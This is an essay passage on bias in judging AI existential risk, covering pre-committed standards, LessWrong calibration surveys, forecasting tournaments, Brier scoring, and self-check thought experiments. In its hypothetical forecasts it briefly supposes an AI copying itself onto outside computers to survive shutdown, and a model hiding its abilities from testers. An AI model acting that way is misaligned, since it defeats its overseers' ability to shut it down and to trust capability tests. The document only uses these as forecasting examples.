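The 2005 paper also has a more practical result, which doesn't depend on settling any of this. When Uhlmann and Cohen had some people say which qualifications the job required *before* learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman, the discrimination disappeared. People who had already said that education mattered most couldn't easily decide afterwards that street experience mattered more.

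Committing to a standard in advance has since worked on a different subject. Tierney and colleagues describe a large 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, in which people read about scientific studies comparing day care with care at home. The studies used different methods, and some people had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw any results. The others found fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, but those who had committed themselves did not.

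Some of the parents and would-be parents believed that home care was better for children but were using day care or planned to, so they had good reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people judge evidence by their hopes, but in Ebersole's data they judged it by what they already believed. Galef's account of soldier mindset gives wishes a large role, yet these people were hard on evidence against their beliefs even when they should have been glad to see it. Committing to a standard still helped, which is useful because people often can't tell whether a wish or an old belief is biasing their judgment.

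Setting a standard in advance keeps it from changing but doesn't make it a good one. An employer who requires police chiefs to be over six feet tall will hire very few women, even when applying the rule consistently.

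## How to check one's own judgment about AI risk

People who set a standard in advance still need to find out later whether it was a good one. Weather forecasters find out the next day. People who estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 get no such feedback. The next ten years could pass without any event that counts against either an estimate of 20% or one of 0.1%.

Most people who know enough about AI to have an informed opinion also have a personal stake in the answer. A researcher at an AI safety nonprofit who decided the danger was small could lose her job and some of her friends. A professor who has told journalists for ten years that the danger is science fiction would have to take it back in public if he changed his mind. Staff at AI companies may own shares and want to believe their work is good for the world, which gives them reasons to understate the risk. They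 also have a reason to exaggerate it, since a dangerous product sounds powerful. Like the athletes judging who should decide about the weight room, each group will tend to see its own position as a source of insight and everyone else's as a source of bias.

### Calling oneself a rationalist

Rationalists were worrying about AI long before most people, and Galef's warning is relevant to their name, which implies that they reason well before they have shown it. If Uhlmann and Cohen are right that thinking about your objectivity makes you act more on what you already believe, calling yourself a rationalist could regularly have that effect, though this is a guess based on shaky experiments.

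Rationalists reply that the word "rationalist" describes an aim. They named their forum LessWrong, many of them prefer the term "aspiring rationalist", and they study biases to learn where to check their own reasoning. If they do check, their judgments should be better than other people's, and the community has tried to measure this by surveying its members.

The older LessWrong surveys had the most respondents. In 2012, CFAR added questions adapted from psychology experiments. On all four questions that could be compared with published research, LessWrong members showed less bias than is typical in that research. Among the most involved members, 32% gave the less biased answer to four out of four questions, compared with 14% of the least involved. Intelligence explains only part of this difference, because even among the lowest-scoring third of the most involved members, 27% did so.

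The same survey also tested calibration, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. It asked for the birth year of Thomas Bayes, whose theorem rationalists are fond of. Of the people who gave their answer a 50% chance of being correct, 17% were correct. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, wondered "what are we even doing here?" A commenter on *2012 survey results* pointed out that a single question can't show calibration, because a question that is harder than it looks makes everybody seem overconfident.

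The 2014 survey asked 1,141 people ten questions. On average, they expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40. The 91 who had attended a CFAR workshop were overconfident by only 0.15 of a question. But so were people with high test scores, and the workshops may attract people who are already careful.

More recent figures are less favorable and come from far fewer people. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Eighty people who made a full set of forecasts in the 2023 survey averaged 0.213, and those who had read nearly all of the Sequences, the community's founding essays, averaged 0.212. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the essays, and the worst had read nearly all of them.

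Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The 2024 survey tested whether members' estimates would break this rule. Half the respondents judged two political events separately and gave the less likely one 23% on average. The other half judged the probability of both happening and gave it 26%. The difference could be random, but the second number should have been clearly lower.

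LessWrong members have probably been somewhat less biased than the usual research participants, but nobody knows how much of the difference is due to LessWrong. The questions, such as when Bayes was born, were also easy to be fair about because the answers rarely affect anyone's friendships.

### Months of argument, little movement

The best evidence on how people reason about AI risk comes from forecasting studies. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, both experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Although the participants had four months and an incentive to share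 their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much.

A smaller study in April and May 2023 focused on AI. It had 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

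The concerned group moved much further than the sceptics in percentage points, but the changes were similar in terms of odds. The concerned group cut its estimate by a quarter, and the sceptics raised theirs by a fifth. Both changes were small given that the concerned group's initial estimate was 250 times the sceptics'.

The two groups started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. Like the two readers of climate science who trusted different experts, the groups could stay far apart without wishful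 thinking on either side.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere belief that AI will become deadly only once it is far more capable. It is harder to explain away the finding that the same people overestimated other participants' long-range estimates. The suggested bias could also affect sceptics, whose forecasts for 2100 carry just as little risk of embarrassment.

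Social pressure may matter too. Both groups in the smaller study said they would learn a lot about AI risk from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This could be conformity or sensible trust in people who follow the evidence closely.

One reader who commented on the study thought the worried had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be some of the most important people in history. A superforecaster could raise their estimate of the risk to 2% and lose little. That seems true of superforecasters, but less true of a professor with ten years of interviews behind him.

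### Whose forecasts have come true

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and experts did better than superforecasters on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI progress, including when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the four actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

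On each of the four questions, experts had thought the actual outcome two to four times as likely as superforecasters had. By Galef's rule for weighing evidence, each result favours the experts' view of AI progress by that factor. Together, the four results are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very fast. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, which badly overstates the evidence.

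Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The real figure was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, but were more accurate only about AI.

Nor did accuracy go with any particular view of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

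Since then, forecasts have been too low in some areas and accurate or too high in others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

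An AI model nearly reached one year-end forecast within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. They predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

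Superforecasters on the same panel have been changing their minds about how important AI will be. Panelists rated its importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the nine months after mid-2025, superforecasters' ratings rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap between them.

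But people can expect AI to be important without expecting it to be dangerous. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters predicted that AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Fast progress has counted against people who dismissed AI risk because they thought the technology would stall, but much less against those who expected powerful AI and thought society would cope.

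### Writing the belief down

A reader who wants to check their own view should first write it as a probability with a date, because a claim like "AI is dangerous" has no date by which it can be judged right or wrong.

Priya and Martin are hypothetical readers. Priya works for an AI safety nonprofit, and Martin is a software engineer who thinks fear of AI is mostly marketing. Both estimate the probability that by the end of 2030, a major AI company will confirm that one of its systems copied itself onto outside computers and kept running after staff tried to shut it down. Priya says 40% and Martin says 3%.

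A single number can hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Priya can write "40%, but anything from 10% to 60% would be reasonable" if that is what she thinks, but she shouldn't use the range to avoid ever being wrong.

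Next, each of them writes down in advance what would change their number. In the 2023 study, sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, and concerned participants said that years of progress without any would reassure them. So Martin might promise to raise his number to 20% if independent testers see a model copy itself without instructions to do so. Priya might promise to lower hers to 15% if testers try hard until the end of 2028 to make a model do this and fail. Committing in advance makes it harder to find fault with the test once the result is in, as it did for the people judging studies of day care.

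This probably won't settle the larger question. In the 2023 study, participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030.

### Five thought experiments

Galef's fifth chapter has five thought experiments for catching bias. In each, a person imagines changing something that shouldn't affect their judgment and checks whether the judgment changes anyway. Galef designed one of them, the status quo test, for choices such as whether to stay in a job, but it adapts easily to beliefs.

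| Test | Priya (worried) | Martin (dismissive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Selective sceptic:** what if the evidence pointed the other way? | A model tried to copy itself in a company's test. If it hadn't, would she have called the test too weak? | If the model had behaved well, would he still have called the test contrived? |
| **Conformity:** what if my friends disagreed? | If the safety researchers she admires all said 5%, would she still say 40%? | If the engineers he has lunch with started to worry, would he still say 3%? |
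| **Outsider:** what would someone else conclude in my place? | What would a person with her knowledge, but not her job or friends, say? | What would an engineer who had never mocked the idea in public say? |
| **Double standard:** would I judge the other side this way? | She discounts reassurance from people with company shares. Does she discount alarm from people with safety grants? | He discounts warnings from charities that raise money on them. Does he discount reassurance from companies with a product to sell? |
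| **Status quo:** would I move to this view if I didn't already hold it? | If she had believed 5% until today, would the evidence take her up to 40%? | If he had believed 40%, would it take him down to 3%? |

Suppose Priya admits that she would have ignored a reassuring result, because a clever model might hide what it can do. That may be a good reason, but if a dangerous model and a safe one are equally likely to pass the test, they are also equally likely to fail it, so she should have ignored an alarming result too. To count an alarming result as evidence, she would have to count a reassuring one as well.

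Martin finds the conformity test uncomfortable. He realizes that he has read very little about the subject and that 3% is roughly the number his colleagues agree with at lunch. They know a lot about software and may still be right. He learns from the test only that he has been relying on their opinion, so he should ask them for their reasons.

### A critic and a record

After testing themselves, Priya and Martin should each show their notes to someone they respect who disagrees with them. It helps to ask something specific, such as which of their reasons is weakest, because people usually just give a polite answer to "Am I being biased?"

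A conversation can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scientists who had run studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. They had often learned under what conditions each side's theory held.

AI systems may soon be useful as extra critics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of questions. Questions about 2100 are certainly among those other kinds.

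Finally, they keep score. Suppose Priya and Martin also forecast three AI developments for 2027. Priya gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and Martin gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two happen and the third doesn't.

- Priya's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, so her Brier score is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18.
- Martin's are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, so his is 0.48 ÷ 3 = 0.16.

Martin wins narrowly. If the third development had happened too, Priya would have won easily, by 0.05 to 0.23. Three questions aren't enough to show which of them is the better forecaster. If Martin's small lead were real and their errors kept varying this much, they would need roughly 700 separate questions to be reasonably sure of it. Even then they would know only who was better at predicting the next year of AI, and in the tournament that kind of accuracy didn't predict people's views on long-run risk.

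The record is still worth keeping because it can expose large errors much sooner. If the things Priya calls 90% likely happen only half the time, she will see that within twenty or thirty forecasts.

### How the checks go wrong

The obvious weakness of the thought experiments is that the person being checked for bias also judges the result. Martin will probably imagine an outsider who is a sensible engineer and agrees with him, and Priya will imagine one who has read the same blog posts she has. People usually can't detect their own bias by introspection, so finding none is weak evidence that they are objective. Priya could do better by asking a friend to describe how a safety test worked without saying who ran it or what it found, and judging the method before she hears the rest.

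People can also display the signs of a scout without being one, by conceding only points they lose nothing by conceding. Rationalists admire those who change their minds, so a rationalist can earn praise by announcing that his estimate of the risk has moved from 30% to 25% while never reconsidering anything that affects his work. A sceptical professor can open every lecture with a charming list of things she wrongly said AI would never do, and then reach the same conclusion as last year.

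Questionnaires about scout mindset share this problem because they ask people to report on themselves. Someone who agrees with "I seek out evidence against my views" may do so or may just like the sentence. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 12 of the 14 people who had completed a CFAR workshop said they were at least somewhat comfortable with calibration, compared with about half of those who had never been to one. The workshop group felt more comfortable, but their forecasts might be no better. The survey also asked whether people had answered honestly and accurately, and all 258 who responded said yes.

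People can use doubt to avoid stating a view. Martin might read about motivated reasoning, conclude that nobody can say anything sensible about AI risk, and then act as if the risk were zero. Priya might say that nobody can rule out disaster and act as if it were likely. Both are still assuming a probability, but they have stopped checking it. Saying "I'm probably biased" is no substitute for checking. When Lindner and colleagues prompted people to consider their possible biases, those people were no fairer to the older applicant.

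People can also use their knowledge of bias to dismiss an opponent's argument without answering it. People who worry about AI risk say that AI company staff can't see the danger because their salaries depend on not seeing it. People who dismiss the risk say that AI safety is a doomsday religion. Either side could be partly right about the other's motives, but that wouldn't show that the other's argument is wrong. A company that sells AI has a motive to persuade people that its model is brilliant at mathematics, but that motive has no bearing on whether a proof the model produces is valid.

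Motives matter when someone asks to be trusted. If Martin tells Priya that his company's internal tests found nothing alarming, she is right to consider that the company pays him. But if he gives her an argument she can follow, she needs to find the step that fails before she rejects it.
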